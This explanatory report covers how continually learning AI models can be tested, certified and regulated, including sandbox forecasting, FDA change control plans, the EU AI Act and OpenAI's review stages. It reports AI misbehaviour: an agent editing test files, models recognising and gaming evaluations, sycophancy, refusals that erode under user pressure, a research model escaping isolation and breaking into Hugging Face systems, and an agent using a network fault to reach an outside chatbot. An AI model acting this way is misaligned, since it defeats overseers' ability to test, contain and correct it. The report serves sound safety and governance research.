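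The result covers only the early part of training and assumes that the path bends in this way. Measuring the bend in a real model would take too much computation, so the fourth power remains a prediction.

The paper also proposes a score for finding risky updates without asking the model any harmful questions:

overlap = Δᵀ*F*Δ

Here Δ is the change in the weights, and *F*, the Fisher information from elastic weight consolidation, measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to changes in each direction. The researchers calculated the score for two small models fine-tuned on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, it was higher for most of the datasets that damaged safety, but not for a set of Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected for their harmful effect. With LoRA, it had no clear relation to the damage. Access to the weights therefore gives a tester more to measure,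 but these measurements still describe only particular updates, as do comparisons of a model's internals before and after training.

### How long a test result lasts

Testers who can't vouch for every future version of a model could at least state how long their report applies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes tests of a model that keeps learning as having a half-life. In its example, experts probe a model to find out whether it can give meaningful help with biological weapons. If the model learns from its users, every conversation could change it a little, until the experts' report describes a system that no longer exists. The Initiative wants regulators to require a stated period of validity and clear triggers for testing again.

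A real half-life has a known rate, but nobody seems to have measured one for a model's values. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests that the evidence for a stable classifier in an unchanging setting may last for years, while an agent in a changing market may need recertification within weeks. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The evidence for one of Bakman and colleagues' fragile models could expire with the first update.

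*R-BED* (2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence an end date and a list of things it depends on. Someone reviews the evidence when the date arrives or when one of those things changes. This avoids constantly rerunning every test, but it works best when the things on the list rarely change. If the list for Composer included its exact weights, all the evidence would need review every five hours. Leaving the weights off would mean assuming that small updates don't matter, which is what the tests were supposed to establish.

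Developers can also foresee that some safety arguments will expire. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model was safe because it lacked the abilities it would need to deceive its developers. The reviewers point out that some of those abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. They recommend that a safety case justify how long it stays valid and name the behaviour that would invalidate it.

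### Testing a series of experiences

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should test how a system changes with experience, because a test of the released version covers only the starting point. They describe a system at any moment by its capabilities and propensities, which together form its behavioural profile. This profile follows a trajectory as the system learns.

They aim to map the profiles a system could reach and estimate how likely each is under ordinary use, and to forecast where a particular copy is heading.

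For the map, they propose sandboxes in which many copies of a system go through long periods of simulated use in parallel. Evaluators can write the experiences in advance, have simulated users react to what the system does, or let the system choose some of its own tasks. The system gets feedback and updates itself the same way it would in the real product. At regular intervals, the sandbox turns off learning, runs a set of tests on the system, and turns learning back on.

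For CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, evaluators could simulate users who push back when it refuses to write malware, and measure its refusal rate after each simulated week. That should reveal a steady decline in refusals before any real user contributed to it. Sandbox testing could also have caught the agents that became less cautious as they collected notes from harmless tasks, provided the regular tests included harmful tasks. It would expose one of Bakman and colleagues' fragile models only if a simulated experience led to an update close enough to the trigger.

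The forecasts would come from monitors trained on the sandbox results. Each run supplies many examples of a system's state, the experiences that followed and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. A monitor learns to predict the profile from the state and the experiences. After release, it could warn an operator that a certain user's copy will probably stop refusing dangerous requests within a month, or that the copy's development has become unpredictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the map to be more useful against accidental drift, and the forecasts more useful against an attacker who steers a system step by step.

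Their paper sets out a research programme but doesn't test it. The nearest existing example, which they credit to Bigelow and colleagues, is a forecast of how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within one conversation.

Researchers have begun testing models on sequences of tasks, mostly with fixed weights. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran tasks from two existing benchmarks either each in a fresh session or up to 40 in a row in one session, with the conversation and files carried over. On the coding tasks, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro all succeeded between 50% and 54% of the time in fresh sessions. In long sessions, Opus and GPT stayed close to their fresh-session scores, while DeepSeek lost an average of 5.9 percentage points across the three sets of tasks.

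Averages concealed other changes. GPT-5.4's success rate on the coding tasks fell by only 0.2 points in long sessions, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. DeepSeek edited existing test files 542 times in long sessions and 56 times in fresh ones, so its behavior changed as well as its performance. An agent's earlier work could also mislead it. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused the script in later tasks without checking whether there were more.

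A long test sequence can be run quickly. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Apple that gives an agent a simulated clock. The clock keeps normal time while the agent works and jumps ahead when nothing is happening, so a simulated month in an office takes hours to run. The agent and its memory system run unmodified, as do any jobs they schedule for the night.

On SCLATE, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code passed 48.8% of checks over 30 simulated workdays with no memory, 65.0% with the built-in memory and 74.0% with an added memory system called GBrain. No memory system was best for every model. Testing the model without its memory would therefore poorly predict the finished agent's performance, and the same could be true of its safety. SCLATE measures ability, not values, but evaluators could add questions about honesty and refusals at the end of each simulated week.

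Self-driving cars offer a closer example for updates to the weights. *ContinualDrive* (2026) applies a series of updates to the software that plans a car's route through traffic and compares each version with the starting one. It counts the situations that the car handles worse than before and reports the worst stage as well as the average. It also repeats the training with a different random seed to separate the effect of the order of updates from chance. The plans run in simulation, which matters because a planner can compare well with recordings of human driving and still do badly when the car follows its plans.

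### Why a forecast might fail

A forecast needs similar experiences to lead to similar behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a learning system may be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences grow exponentially. If a difference of size δ grows at rate λ, then after time *t* it is

δe^(λ*t*)

If an error in measuring the model's starting state doubles every ten sessions, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after 100 sessions, and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 100 sessions.

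A system could also have several attractors, which are states it tends to stay in once it reaches them. For example, a memory system might retrieve notes that lead it to write more like them. Every sandbox run could settle into a harmless state even though a rare series of experiences would lead to a harmful one. In both cases, no number of good runs can rule out the problem, though a single bad run would prove it exists.

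Successful test runs give some statistical assurance. If 300 simulated users, chosen at random from a realistic population, all end up with a safe copy of the model, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such users would get an unsafe one. With a million customers, that still allows almost 10,000 unsafe copies. The result gives no assurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose the model's experiences at random.

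Pacchiardi and colleagues hope that developers will design systems that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, which makes two copies with different histories more alike when they go through the same experiences. If each session halved the difference between them, ten sessions would cut it to about a thousandth. But the copies would also forget, because a lesson from ten sessions ago would have almost no influence unless something had repeated it. Another option is to stop a copy from learning before forecasts become unreliable. This is safer but gives up some of the benefit of learning.

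Some people would say that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true and want to test it with experiments on today's systems. Existing output filters, which some people consider sufficient, can still block plainly harmful text, but they may miss an ability the system gained after developers designed them, or detect it too late.

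Testing every copy after every update, as researchers often do with simpler learning systems, is too expensive when each user has a separate copy. With a million users, daily updates and 1,000 test questions per update, the developer would have to generate and grade a billion answers a day. A sandbox with 300 simulated users, each tested at 50 points with 1,000 questions each time, would need 15 million answers per release, though the developer would also have to simulate the users' experiences.

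Testing only a sample saves work, but the developer has to accept that most real copies will never take the full test. Forecasts that take little compute could help decide which ones should. The arrangement also depends on developers cooperating, since Pacchiardi and colleagues leave open how rules might require them to. The next section covers approval rules for products that keep learning.

### When a model learns from being tested

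Frequent testing also creates a problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that is still learning also learns from its tests. If pleasing the examiners counts as a success, the model may learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe.

Switching learning off during the tests, as in Pacchiardi and colleagues' sandbox, prevents the most direct form of this. If an agent has a memory, the tester should also work on a copy and delete it afterwards. But a model that trains on new web pages can still learn about tests, because some of those pages will discuss how laboratories evaluate AI systems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such knowledge can make a model score as safer.

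Models already recognise some tests. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who searched only for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

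A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Donnelly and colleagues cite some studies in which models that mentioned being tested behaved more safely, and another in which adding or removing such remarks had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. The effect probably varies with the model and the test.

A tester with access to the weights can look for signs of recognition in the network's internal activity, but this did not work reliably when Donnelly and colleagues tried it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each answer. Ten probes, 22 readings from a method that translates internal activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about that activity all failed to predict the sign reliably.

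With a prompt that encouraged the marking habit, the model put the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a well-known exam, but in only 5.0% of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. It had mostly learned to recognise exam questions, so the result may not carry over to a model that recognises safety tests. However, Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy because the cues were obvious.

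This is a particular risk in a sandbox, because a system that spends months in simulation has plenty of time to notice that its users aren't real. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system might explore differently if it realised this. Evaluators could use real tasks and conversations where privacy allows, and check the sandbox's predictions against a sample of deployed copies. If deployed copies behave worse than sandboxed ones after similar experiences, the system may be treating the sandbox as a test, or the simulation may be unrealistic.

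Testing a model on tasks very different from its training also helps. Froger and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights on long sessions of assistant tasks, such as managing email and calendars, then tested it on coding tasks in different software. Working in one long session lowered its score by 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 for a model trained on the same assistant tasks one at a time. This is better evidence of a general improvement than a test on more assistant tasks would have been.

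*When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) applies a similar separation to the decision to accept an update, for robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections. The developer commits to a candidate update before testing it in fresh environments, and keeps the test results out of the learning process. Under the paper's proposal, developers also count the useful updates that the check rejects, because a check that rejected everything would have a perfect safety record while the robot learned nothing.

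## Rules for products that keep learning: medical devices and the EU AI Act

In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell software for reading medical scans, and it usually needs permission again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for a machine whose design changes every few years, but a company whose model retrains on new scans could have to file one application after another.

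### Permission for changes that haven't happened yet

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker apply for a device and a set of later changes at the same time. The agency introduced the idea in 2019, and Congress later wrote it into law. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance, and officials explained the version before it in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). A plan is optional and has three parts:

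- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will make the change, and whether every copy of the device will get it or only some.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

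Before releasing a change, the maker checks that the plan lists it and that the work followed the protocol and met the acceptance criteria. If so, the maker records the change in its own files and releases it without asking the FDA. If not, it will probably have to apply again.

The webinar gives the example of a hypothetical device that examines live images and highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make the software faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves alone) stay above set levels. After retraining, the software is 20% faster and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, so the maker can release the update. The maker then wants to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't cover dose changes, so the maker has to apply again, however well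 the software performs.

The FDA also specifies that the impact assessment should compare each changed version with the device as it was before any changes, not with the previous version. A similar rule covers competing devices, many of which reach the market because their makers show that they are equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the new one must be shown to be equivalent to the version the FDA authorised, not to a later version.

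A retrained device can still meet a fixed pass mark when it has become better for some patients and worse for others. Suppose a test set contains 900 cancers of a common type and 100 of a rare one. The original device finds 855 of the common cancers and 85 of the rare ones. The retrained version finds 873 and 67. Both versions have a sensitivity of 94%, but the share of rare cancers missed rises from 15% to 33%. A protocol with a separate pass mark for each type would catch this, if someone thought of the distinction when writing it.

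Even so, a plan is much easier to write for a cancer detector than for a chatbot. The detector can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, and its maker can count both. In April 2025 ChatGPT flattered users too much, a failure that OpenAI's release tests didn't measure.

### How much learning a plan can cover

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. Suitable changes include improving accuracy by retraining on the same kind of data, supporting a new source of the same signal, and adding a version for a particular group of patients once enough data exists. In its principles for these plans, the FDA describes them as "focused and bounded".

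According to the National Law Review, the guidance also applies to changes that software makes automatically, so it does not exclude continuous learning. The FDA considers these changes more complex and suggests that makers set clear limits on the range of automatic updates. It strongly encourages makers to discuss plans for automatic changes, or for changes that differ from site to site, with the agency before applying. In the webinar's more modest example, the maker retrains the model and tests it before release.

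Plans don't seem to be common yet. IntuitionLabs reports limited adoption among the devices one analyst followed, though that is not a rate for the whole market. It also notes that a device can have a plan without learning continuously. So an authorised plan is not evidence that the FDA has accepted a device that learns in use.

If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device. This makes it fairly safe to propose an ambitious plan, but a maker that withdraws its plan has to sell the device without the advance permission it wanted.

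### What the EU AI Act says about learning systems

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to diagnose disease. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for accuracy, data, human oversight and other matters. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

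Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn after sale. A change in such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

For example, the provider of a recruitment system might state that it will retrain the model every month on new applications and hiring results, and keep its accuracy within certain limits. The monthly updates would then need no new assessment. If the provider later offered the same system for choosing which employees to dismiss, its purpose would have changed, so the exemption would not apply.

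Unwanted side effects are harder to classify. Suppose the monthly retraining also teaches the model to mark down people who have taken time off to care for a child. The provider planned the retraining but not this result. On a natural reading, the exemption covers only the changes that the provider described, so a side effect that broke the Act's requirements would count as a substantial modification. But the provider would have to notice it first, and the law doesn't supply a way to find unplanned changes.

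Article 15(4) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it receives later, and to put suitable safeguards in place. In the recruitment example, the company finds out how well people perform only if it hires them. If the model wrongly gives low scores to graduates of one college, the company hires few of them, and the next round of training data contains little evidence of the mistake. The provider could reduce the problem by sending some applicants to a human interviewer regardless of their scores.

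ChatGPT's goblins spread through a similar loop, because OpenAI's training data included answers from earlier models. But a general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, so this duty wouldn't normally apply to it.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the original general deadline of 2 August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

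| Kind of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products that already come under EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices belong to the later group, as the National Law Review explains.

Article 111(2) gives a grace period to systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, and the amendments clarified the scope of that period. In the 2024 text, such a system generally came under the rules only if its design later changed significantly. This gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. It is less clear how the test applies to a system that keeps learning, because its weights may change a great deal while its design stays the same.

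### When a general-purpose model needs a new report

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including large language models. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company does this for its most advanced models and also covers California's law on frontier AI.

Under the framework, OpenAI assesses a model's risks before release and writes a report explaining why they are acceptable. It also records foreseeable conditions under which that explanation might no longer hold. It commits to assess the risks again and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting them has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident.

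OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The exception for unchanged capabilities is the least suited to a model that keeps learning, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests while keeping most of its abilities. The broader rule about undermined assumptions could still require an update in that case, but OpenAI would need some reason to suspect the change. If a company releases models often, the month-long exception could also apply at successive six-monthly checks, although each new model would presumably get its own report.

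OpenAI's framework also allows lighter tests when the company releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed, but it doesn't require them after every update. The framework concerns severe harm, such as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably not have counted as severe harm, even though OpenAI judged it bad enough to withdraw.

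### Reviews from research to release

Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, giving more people access to a model also triggers testing. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its requirements after a July incident in which a research model escaped its isolated environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

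During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also replays records of real work by Codex to measure the model's general tendencies. These replays could reveal changes that a list of test questions would miss, at least in coding.

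According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and automated attacks before public release, and outside organisations test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from internal use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model itself.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should also check safety during training, by producing structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

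These reviews suit a model that finishes training before its release, but a model that learns from its users continues training afterward. If its weights changed during live conversations, it would be in training and on public release at the same time, which would conflict with OpenAI's main safeguard for training, keeping the model off the internet. A company can avoid this conflict by collecting users' reactions first and then training a separate copy in isolation. It must then decide whether each new copy needs the full release review or only the lighter tests.

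### Updates several times a day

Composer's five-hour cycle is a useful test of whether these rules could work for frequently updated products, although Composer is not a medical device and, as a coding assistant, is not obviously a high-risk system under the AI Act.

A change control plan could cover updates this frequent by listing "retraining on new data of the same kind" once and applying the same protocol to each update. The EU exemption could work the same way. The difficulty is carrying out the protocol about 1,750 times a year.

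Testing takes time. The maker of a cancer detector, for example, needs scans with confirmed diagnoses, and confirming a diagnosis can take days. The company could reuse an old set of scans, but the results become less reliable if it repeatedly uses the same set to choose between versions. The FDA also recommends that makers update the labelling after each change to describe the change, the supporting data and current performance. Doctors could not keep up with several new descriptions a day.

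Frequent updates also make rare testing errors add up. Suppose one update in 20 is harmful and the test misses one harmful update in 20. A company that updates its product four times a year would release a harmful version about once a century. At one update every five hours, it would release more than four a year. To get back to one a century, it would need a test that missed only about one harmful update in 8,800.

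Counting versions doesn't help much either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative finds no natural point at which a model becomes a new version, whether after a million conversations or ten million. This causes problems after an accident as well as before release. Liability rules depend on someone being able to identify the decision that caused the harm, but the fault may come from the original training, later learning or a combination of the two.

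### Continuous certification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes replacing one-off approval with continuous certification, in which regulators monitor a model's behaviour in real time, but says the idea still needs developing. The developer might run an agreed set of tests after every update and send the results straight to the regulator. The certificate would remain valid while the results stayed within agreed limits, including a limit on drift from the approved version.

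This would remove the need to list every change in advance or to decide what counts as a version. An unplanned change would matter as soon as it affected a test result, whatever its cause. Changes that affected no test results would remain hidden, however often the regulator checked.

The arrangement would also create risks. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, auditors would need continuing access to the training data, the update process and the current weights. If a product learns from its users, the training data includes their conversations or medical scans, so each auditor becomes another possible source of a leak. Every extra copy of the weights, which are also valuable, gives thieves another target. Constant testing also gives the model more chances to learn from its tests.

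Regulators would need staff to investigate alarms. If a test raises an alarm after 1% of harmless updates, a product that updates every five hours would produce about 17 false alarms a year. With 200 such products, a regulator would have nearly ten a day to investigate. Looser limits would reduce false alarms but let more harmful updates through.

Someone also has to act quickly when an alarm is genuine. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI used a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. An outside regulator would probably be slower unless it had the power to halt updates automatically. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output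 within 35 seconds, but working out which earlier version to restore is harder than stopping a faulty model.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer a way to avoid some of this work. They argue that full retesting after every update is often impractical because of the computation, the delay or the lack of access to the original data. They suggest that regulators could instead accept the proof behind the method's certified region of weights as evidence of safety. A change control plan could then define that region instead of listing individual changes, and an update that stayed inside it would need no new test of the certified property. Because the method doesn't yet work on whole large networks, the maker of a simple image classifier could use it long before the developer of a chatbot could.
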